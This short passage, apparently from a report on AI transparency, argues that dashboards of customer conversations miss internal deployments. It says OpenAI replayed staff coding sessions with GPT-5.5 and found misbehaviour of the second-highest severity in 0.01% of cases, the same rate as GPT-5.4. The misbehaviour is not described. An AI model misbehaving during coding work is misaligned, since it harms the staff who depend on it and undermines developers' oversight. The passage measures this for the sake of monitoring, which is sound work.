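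A dashboard about customers' conversations would also miss internal uses such as ongoing AI research, which *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists among the gaps in release-day reports. The dashboard therefore needs some internal measures, which OpenAI has started to develop. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI replayed parts of its own staff's coding sessions with the new model and found misbehaviour at the second-highest severity level in 0.01% of cases, the same rate as for GPT-5.4.
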